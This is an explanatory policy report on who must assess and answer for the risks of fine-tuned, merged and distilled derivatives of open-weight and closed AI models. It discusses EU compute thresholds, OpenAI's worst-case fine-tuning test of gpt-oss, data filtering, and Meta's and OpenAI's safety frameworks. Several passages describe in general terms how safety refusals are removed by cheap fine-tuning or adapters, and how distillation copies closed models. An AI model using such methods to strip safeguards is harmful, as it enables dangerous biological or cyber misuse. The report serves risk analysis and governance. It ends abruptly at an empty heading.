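# Who answers for fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of AI models

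## How released models are modified, and by whom

AI models rarely stay as their developers released them. Other companies, researchers and hobbyists train them further, combine them, shrink them, or use their outputs to train new models, and often publish the results for others to modify again. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found that the family trees linking models to their modified versions vary widely in size and shape. The original developer has usually tested its own model, sometimes for dangerous abilities. Those test results may not hold for modified versions, and law and company policy only partly settle who has to check.

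Models derived from a released model mostly inherit a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and each weight sets the strength of the connection between two units. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The first stage, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Shorter stages then turn the result into, for example, an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The abilities and the refusals are stored in the same weights, so anyone who can edit the weights can change either.

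The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access through a website or an API, a channel by which other companies' software sends requests and receives outputs. A closed developer can watch how people use the model, put filters around it, and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two contrasting cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and at times encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Some developers of closed models do let customers modify them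 by selling fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the developer's machines do the training, and the customer uses the altered model without holding its weights.

### What people do to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less of it than in pre-training. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Another method, which takes fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a large table of weights $W$ fixed and trains two thin tables, $U$ and $V$, whose product is added to it, so that the model runs on $W + UV$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If $U$ has 16 columns and $V$ has 16 rows, the adapter for $W$ holds about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A modifier can publish the adapter alone,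 which is useless without the original model, or add it to the original weights and publish a complete model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps models on Hugging Face, found that most generative models there rely on adapters.

Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic. The simplest method averages each weight, so one that is 0.8 in one model and 0.6 in another becomes 0.7 in the merged model. Merging arbitrary models generally doesn't work. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the usual condition, which is that all the models must be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because only then are their weights close enough to blend. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how ancestry predicts performance, includes many merges in its family of 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Merging needs no new training data and hardly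 any computing, and merged language models are often more popular than the models that went into them.

Distillation copies behaviour and leaves the weights where they are. The distiller sends questions to a teacher model, collects the outputs, and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The student can be much smaller and have a different internal design, and the teacher can be closed, since its outputs are all the distiller needs. Developers do this to their own models all the time to get cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out before accusing three Chinese laboratories of doing it to Anthropic's models without permission. As few as 1,000 examples from a leading model have been enough for some researchers to produce a highly capable student. (That figure is for fine-tuning a student that already had an expensive pre-training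 behind it, so it is not the price of a capable model from nothing.)

Definitions of "derivative" differ on whether they include distilled models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of power in the model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, which excludes a student model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs. For questions of risk, it is more useful to define a derivative as any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

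Quantisation stores the same weights with less precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on hardware that a small firm can afford. The rounding can change the model's behaviour slightly, but people mostly treat a quantised copy as the same model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, leaves quantised copies out of its count of derivatives because they would dominate it.

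### Training compute

Regulators want some measure of how big a model is, and of how much a modifier has changed it, that they can work out without testing anything. The one they have settled on is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model a good estimate is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

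where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. Each token costs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) on its way forward through the network, and about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust each weight. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, one worked example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

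The formula is for dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many of the largest open models use only some of their weights on each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its compute about eighteenfold. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

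Two thresholds in the EU rules depend on training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission treats a model that generates language as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model belongs to the strictest class, models with systemic risk. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it is a worse proxy for the effect of a modification, because a small amount of training on the right data can change a model a good deal.

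### The people involved, and one example

The original developer trains the model that others build on. A modifier, which the Commission calls a "downstream modifier", is anyone else who changes the model's weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use a broader term, "downstream developer", which also covers people who build software around a model without changing its weights. Their examples range from individuals and academics to multinationals, and include some malicious actors.

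A model hub such as Hugging Face stores and distributes model files. It can take a model down, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A hosting company runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, so it could in principle monitor the traffic or switch a model off. A deployer uses a model in a product or service. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, even if it has never trained a model. One firm can have several of these roles at once. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. In the Commission's view, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository, such as a hub, remains its provider.

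New derivatives come from a small and shrinking number of base models. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen models were the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Meta's Llama was the base for 11%. These shares are approximate because they could count only derivatives whose uploaders had named a parent model on Lambert and Brand's list. Those who modify the models are numerous and spread across many countries, and it is now ordinary for a European firm to build a derivative of a Chinese model.

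A small invented chain is enough to show the difficulties:

- **Developer A** releases an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, a standard size for years, after training it on 15 trillion tokens. That is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes it a general-purpose model under the Commission's criterion but leaves it under the systemic-risk line.
- **Developer B**, a start-up that wants a model for medical clinics, fine-tunes A's model on 1 billion tokens and publishes the result. By the same formula that costs 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP (somewhat less with an adapter).
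- **Developer C** merges B's model with another fine-tuned version of A's and publishes that. C does no training at all.
- **Developer D** buys a large number of answers from a closed model that some other company sells, and trains a small model of its own on them.

B's compute is one fifteen-thousandth of A's. This is realistic, since Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training. It is also far below one third of the original compute, the threshold above which the Commission would normally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model. D has not changed anyone's weights and so is not a modifier of the closed model, though D's model is plainly a derivative of it.

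### Why A's tests may not cover B, C and D

A company in A's position may well have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Typically the developer checks whether the model could give real help with something such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If it could, or if the developer can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse or by filtering out harmful requests and outputs. The resulting safety judgment applies to one particular set of weights, often with particular filters around it.

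Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the filters. Removing refusals takes slightly more effort, though not much, because they are part of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the older experiments on this. One group undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model the same size as A's, with a LoRA adapter and under $200 of computing. Another needed only about 100 examples to do much the same to the models it tried. Fine-tuning on harmless data has also been found to weaken refusals, so B, who has no bad intentions, might unknowingly publish a model that refuses less than A's did.

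Those were 2023-era models, and developers have since worked on making safeguards harder to remove. But Casper and colleagues still conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to increase how much fine-tuning and data that takes.

A derivative may also be more capable than the original. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving a finished model, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of those techniques change how the model is prompted or connect it to tools, leaving the weights untouched, so the result doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Still, if A found its model too weak to be dangerous in some field, someone else's improved version needs to be assessed again.

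There may be no test results for C's merged model, even if A and B were both careful. In D's case, the closed model's filters stay on its owner's servers. Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible, but its post gives no test results to support this.

Williams and colleagues looked for verified cases of harm from modified models and found them "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that the modification, rather than the underlying model, caused the damage. The evidence is much firmer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, though the existence of such a model is not itself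 a harm. Much modification is what open release is meant to allow. A, for example, probably knows little about clinics and was never going to build B's model.

Part of the problem is that no one involved knows about every step. The developer who releases a model can't foresee every way others will use its weights. Someone who modifies the model may know little about how the developer trained and tested it, and people who use the modified version may know its maker only as a name on a web page.

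Three questions apply to A, B, C and D. Who must assess the risk of each new model, under the law or a company's own promises? Who can assess it, given what each of them knows and can afford to test? And who answers for the harm if B's model gives a clinic dangerous advice, or if somebody uses C's to do damage?

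## Testing what modification could do before weights are released

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that a developer can't take its weights back once it has published them. Developer A therefore has to run any test meant to affect the release decision before publication. The test also has to account for models that nobody has made yet, so A needs to estimate how dangerous a capable modifier could make its weights.

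Developers of open-weight models have often reported the rate at which the published model refuses unsafe requests, which is easier to measure than what a modified version could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that determined attackers may modify the model, and propose that the developer first build the dangerous version privately and test it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such a test a necessary step before open release.

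### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran their test on gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training took 2.1 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, which is nearly a quarter of that total and a lot for fine-tuning.

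The team trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the remaining field in OpenAI's safety framework, because they judged the model too far from the danger level OpenAI calls "High" for modest extra training to matter. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

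A model's test scores as released can understate what it could do after modification. On a set of long written questions about making biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but after the hostile fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It did worse on two tests that depend on laboratory experience: ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and a similar test built from experts' unpublished procedures. It stayed below the expert baselines on both, even though the team had added training data to address that weakness.

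For comparison, the team tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, along with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. (In the model card, which reports results for the final weights rather than a near-final version, o3 leads on that test too.) SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

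In cybersecurity, extra training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the model's score on harder, professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues blame general failings, such as bad time management and giving up too early, more than any lack of hacking knowledge. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not on a live system, where every failed attempt risks discovery.

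OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even with this treatment.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI had asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Seventeen had come from METR (2025), which marked six as urgent. Among other things, METR wanted training data closer to ProtocolQA, a clearer account of the attacker's resources, and refusal rates from before and after the fine-tuning, so that readers could tell a model that won't answer from one that can't. OpenAI did at least part of what each urgent item asked. (It says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's own table adds up to 8.)

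METR had asked what score would make a model High. This is the important one among the urgent items, and METR considers it only partly settled. ProtocolQA mattered so much because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations, so ProtocolQA seemed to be what kept o3 below High. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision holistically, and later that it had internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 or worse, but not how far o3 was from the High threshold.

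METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR gave no opinion on whether to release the weights. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, and METR removed one passage at the company's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change. The review was still fairly substantial for an outside check, since the reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and OpenAI reran parts of the study in response to their comments.

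### Two releases in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, ran a test of this kind on Inkling, which it released in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, so Inkling is partly a product of distillation.

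Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, work by four outside organisations, and versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small that the company fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The company reports that these versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores alone wouldn't show.

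As described, this test is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines mentions training its models to comply, but doesn't mention trying to make them better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores, so readers have to take "comparable" on trust. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

Z.AI instead staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the company cited dual-use risks (the same abilities serve attack and defence) and first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues offer this as an example for other developers, though Z.AI co-authored the framework and they give no test results. Staged release has one clear advantage over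 a private test, which is that the developer can still withhold the weights if the partners find something alarming.

### Added risk and absolute risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. This comparison measures what is usually called marginal risk, the increase in danger that a release causes beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Absolute risk is the danger of the model itself, whatever else is available. A model can therefore have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if equally dangerous models are already available.

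As an example with invented numbers, suppose developer A scores models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous biological ability, always after worst-case fine-tuning. Under an added-risk rule, A releases a model if it scores at most 3 points above the best open-weight model already out. Under an absolute rule, A releases a model if it scores below 60.

| Best open model already out | A's model | Added-risk rule | Absolute rule |
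|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 67 | Release (1 point added) | Withhold (over 60) |
| 30 | 45 | Withhold (15 points added) | Release (under 60) |

The top row illustrates the best argument for looking at added risk. If a model scoring 66 is already on thousands of machines, A protects hardly anyone by holding back one that scores 67, and it deprives people like Developer B of a better starting point. But under this approach, the least careful developer sets the standard for all the others.

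The added-risk rule also allows risk to rise gradually over successive releases. Suppose the best open model scores 50, and four companies in turn release models that score 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each model adds only 3 points, so each passes. The last one exceeds the absolute limit, although no company has made a decision that looks reckless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding. Wallace and colleagues, who relied heavily on added risk for gpt-oss, caution that developers should also consider absolute risk for the same reason. The leading developer has the most reason to apply an absolute limit, since its release becomes everyone else's baseline.

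Added risk is also hard to measure, partly because it falls as other open models improve, even if the weights under test are no safer. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss somewhat stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI's follow-up comparisons with them supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

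The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but left the rival models as they were. In the invented scores, suppose that a rival scores 40 as released and 48 after the same fine-tuning, while A's model scores 47 after it. A would record 7 added points when the true figure is minus 1. This error overstates the added risk and makes the developer more cautious, so it strengthens OpenAI's finding that the added risk was small. It doesn't help with an absolute judgement, which needs a defensible threshold, whether at 60 or elsewhere. METR asked for such a threshold and didn't get one.

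### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If the worst-case version turns out too dangerous, A can withhold the weights or try to build a model that is hard to make dangerous. Around 2024, several research groups worked on training methods to make a finished model resist later tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other people could consistently undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Some of the methods also damaged the model's other abilities. The safeguards were probably easy to undo because training applied at the end mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

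O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. They removed related documents from the training data, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one variant a small classifier then cleared the harmless ones in the data for the last stage of training. The stricter variant removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for the training itself.

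The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge. They substantially resisted hostile fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood in the same experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text quickly ruined the older kind of safeguard, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. For A, who expects thousands of well-meaning modifiers, that may matter as much as resistance to attackers.

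O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is a small amount. It is about 0.06% of what the model was originally trained on, and less than a third of what Developer B uses for its clinic model. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars to spend. Anyone able to run a few thousand training steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the cost of good data will limit attackers. The biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much protection this gives.

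Filtering also fails when the knowledge comes from outside the model. When the test supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding one of the older safeguards helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other groups that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text, perhaps because abusive language doesn't require rare knowledge.

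The result may not carry over to a model like A's. The models in the study were a tenth the size of A's, had no training as assistants, and took mostly multiple-choice tests. The check for side effects left out virology and medical genetics, which a clinic might well need, because they overlap with the filtered material. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were also less encouraging. It filtered out hazardous material and halved several sets of biology-related data, then compared the model with its closed o4-mini, for which it had not made the same cuts. The two did about equally well on biology, so the halving apparently made little difference. The findings are compatible because OpenAI's cut was much milder than O'Brien's, but a developer can't assume that filtering will work regardless of how much data it removes.

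Later evidence is mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a study published by the data company Scale, found that fine-tuning specialised biology models could in some cases rapidly restore what filtering had excluded. These models learn patterns in biological sequences, so the result may not carry over to language models. Tse and colleagues still rate filtering among the most durable defences available. They also describe work on confining chosen abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could hold back at release, but researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. Thinking Machines calls removing dangerous knowledge an open research question, which seems right. For now, a developer should base the decision to publish weights on the model's scores without its safeguards.

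### Attackers outside the test

Even a careful worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what someone could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their test may have fallen short. Their training data was small and had no examples of newly discovered real-world software flaws, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They also didn't combine gpt-oss with other models, which might have raised its scores. A merged model like C's is even harder to anticipate, because some of the models merged into it may not exist when A runs the test.

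Published weights stay the same while the methods for using them improve. When OpenAI ran its test in 2025, no model could complete a simulated network attack unaided. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Mythos is a different, closed model, but attackers can use newer systems to help them modify older ones. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that engineering skill is a fragile barrier because AI agents increasingly supply it. The remaining barrier is cost, and an estimate of it made at release will go out of date.

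People can also use a dangerous version without being able to make it themselves. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else. OpenAI's choice of a rich and skilled attacker was therefore sensible, even though such attackers are few. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again whenever the training data, training methods or form of release changes materially. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and a stripped one grows with model size, so a reassuring result for a small model is weak evidence about its larger successor.

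OpenAI's test also left out people who modify the model without meaning harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. If the start-up had more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, the test did not cover this case, whether the start-up made the model more dangerous deliberately or by accident.

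## What safety frameworks say about modified versions

METR's biology start-up retrains an open-weight model and publishes the result. If the original developer has promised to test such versions, or to act when someone finds one dangerous, the promise should be in its safety framework. Meta and OpenAI are useful to compare because Meta has released open models for more than a decade, while OpenAI mostly sells access to closed ones.

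Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The harms it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Bad advice from Developer B's clinic model would probably not fall under either framework.

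| | Meta | OpenAI (*Frontier Governance Framework*) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat release of weights separately? | Yes. Meta considers attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". | Only in general terms. Safeguards depend on "the model's release and distribution strategy". |
| Does it require tests of modified versions? | Meta fine-tunes and tests the model itself before releasing weights. Small later changes "inherit the same risk threshold". | OpenAI reassesses if its model's abilities "materially change through further post-training". It has no rule for outsiders' versions. |
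| Does a more dangerous derivative reopen the assessment? | Not expressly. Meta updates its report after any change that "materially alters our previous risk assessment". | Not expressly. OpenAI updates its report if the basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined". |
| Do modifiers have duties? | No. Meta offers "guidance to model deployers". | No. |
| Does it cover distillation by others? | No. | No. |

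Both companies therefore have a general clause under which they could respond to a dangerous derivative, but neither has promised to look for such derivatives. Neither document covers distillation. Both cover security at length, but those measures protect the weights from theft, and Developer D never needs the weights. Meta lists strict rate limits, identity controls and abuse monitoring among its possible safeguards against cyber misuse. As a side effect, these might slow down someone collecting answers in bulk.

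### Meta's tests and its rule for small changes

Meta commits to training a model further in the dangerous fields before releasing its weights, to estimate the upper limit of what it could do. Meta may also remove the model's refusals for testing. This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss and, as written, goes further than Thinking Machines' test of Inkling. Meta applies the same rule to closed models if it might let customers fine-tune them. In cybersecurity, the rating depends on the form of release, so a model that passes as a closed product could fail if its weights were to be released.

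Meta's rule for later changes is weaker. If a "non-material" modification raises a model's dangerous abilities, Meta presumes that the new version belongs in the same risk class as the old one and needs at least equivalent safeguards. Meta requires a full new report only for larger changes, such as a substantial increase in computing, a materially more capable version, or one that has crossed a risk threshold. This sensibly avoids retesting after every minor update, but someone may have to test a version to find out whether the change was material.

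Meta's cybersecurity threshold shows how this could go wrong. Its first check uses simple hacking puzzles and a measure called pass@10, the probability that a model solves a puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that stays below 75% in every category of puzzle counts as moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and moves on to harder, more realistic tests. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of solving each puzzle in a category on any one attempt. Its pass@10 is

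$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 72\%.$$

If fine-tuning raises the success rate per attempt from 12% to 14%, pass@10 becomes about 78%. That increase is enough to require the harder tests, though it might look trivial to the person who did the fine-tuning. For an open-weight release, Meta should already have tried this kind of fine-tuning, so the danger is that someone else later does it better.

The rule also mentions only modifications that increase ability. Meta's framework covers how a model tends to behave as well, and gives example limits for tests of honesty and misaligned behaviour once a model is capable enough. Fine-tuning could make a model less honest without making it better at biology or hacking, and the small-changes rule doesn't address that case.

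The rule covers Meta's own work. Meta defines frontier AI as a new or substantially modified model "that we are developing for deployment", and the triggers for a new report refer to releases of its own models. If Meta had made Developer A's model, its framework would not oblige B to test the clinic version or C to test the merged one. The framework doesn't mention merging. Meta says it may explore how a model could be combined with others to divide up a task, but each model would keep its own weights.

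### Releasing a model that needs safeguards

Under the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk. The new version allows deployment if Meta has shown that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. It also broadens the definition of high-risk, so more models should receive that rating. A model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

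For open weights, how strict a safety standard is depends on which attacks the safeguards must survive. Meta's example of its standard for biology is a safe-response rate of at least 80% on BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon, and at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss reduced refusals to nearly zero. If Meta's range of attacks includes fine-tuning, a high-risk biology model that depends on refusals could hardly qualify for open release. If it includes only clever prompts, meeting the 40% threshold provides very little assurance once people have the weights. Meta says that safeguards must withstand attacks that are realistic for the form of release, which suggests that fine-tuning is included, but the example doesn't make this clear.

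Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta's framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires an updated report, so Meta may soon have to write one. That report should show whether, and how hard, Meta tried in testing to make the model more dangerous, and what score would have stopped the release.

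Weights can also remain in use after a company changes the rules under which it released them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after version 1.0, and Microsoft says it expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) significantly. Meta says it "may choose to" reassess certain models when its framework changes. Someone modifying a model could therefore be building on weights that passed under an old standard, with nobody obliged to check them against the new one.

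### What OpenAI's policies add

OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better ways of using models keep appearing. It also promises to record the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting a model's risk. For an open-weight model, one obvious condition is that someone removes its refusals, but OpenAI does not specifically promise to record that one.

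OpenAI's second policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers practices that may go beyond its legal duties. When OpenAI published the current version, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Adler was pleased with the update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The omission is odd because an early version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, noted that fine-tuning may bring out abilities that ordinary testing misses. Four months after Adler's complaint, OpenAI released gpt-oss with a fine-tuning study more thorough than most, though a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a written commitment.

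OpenAI has since begun changing the policy again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite began after the company's Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber ability, and that new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Such monitoring works only while OpenAI runs the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only the alignment training would remain in the model if its weights were published, because the other measures depend on OpenAI running it.

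OpenAI and Meta have defined some dangers in a way that avoids the gradual rise in risk from one release to the next. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Several of Meta's cyber scenarios compare the cost of an attack with what it would be without frontier AI. Under these definitions, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a dangerous derivative that is already online. It is less clear how strictly the companies will apply these definitions, because OpenAI relied heavily on comparisons with existing open models when it released gpt-oss, and Meta still includes comparable models in its reports for context.

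### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't make clear what that means in practice, and the Code describes a process for doing it. Developer A's model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so A could publish the weights without following the chapter.

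Companies that sign the chapter accept that risk assessment has many steps and that model evaluations belong throughout the model's life. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. For an open-weight model, the natural reading is that signatories should continue these assessments after release, since that is when other people start removing the safeguards. It is much less clear how far this extends to individual derivatives, of which there may be thousands.

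OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary of how it follows the Code, has more concrete rules for updating reports. OpenAI will reassess a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

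OpenAI won't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code. The exemption for unchanged abilities fits open weights badly, because the file OpenAI published stays the same even if an outsider's fine-tuned version is far better at writing malware. OpenAI could correctly say that its own model hasn't changed. A regulator could reply that the original risk assessment depended on an assumption, now false, that nobody would achieve this. The regulator's argument seems better where the assessment relied on an estimate of what modifiers could do, as it did for gpt-oss.

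Showing that a derivative is "similarly safe" also takes more than showing that it has similar abilities. B's clinic model might score the same as A's model on every test of dangerous ability but refuse fewer harmful requests. B would therefore have to test refusals as well, preferably with the tests A used, which A would need to have published.

### Releases in 2026

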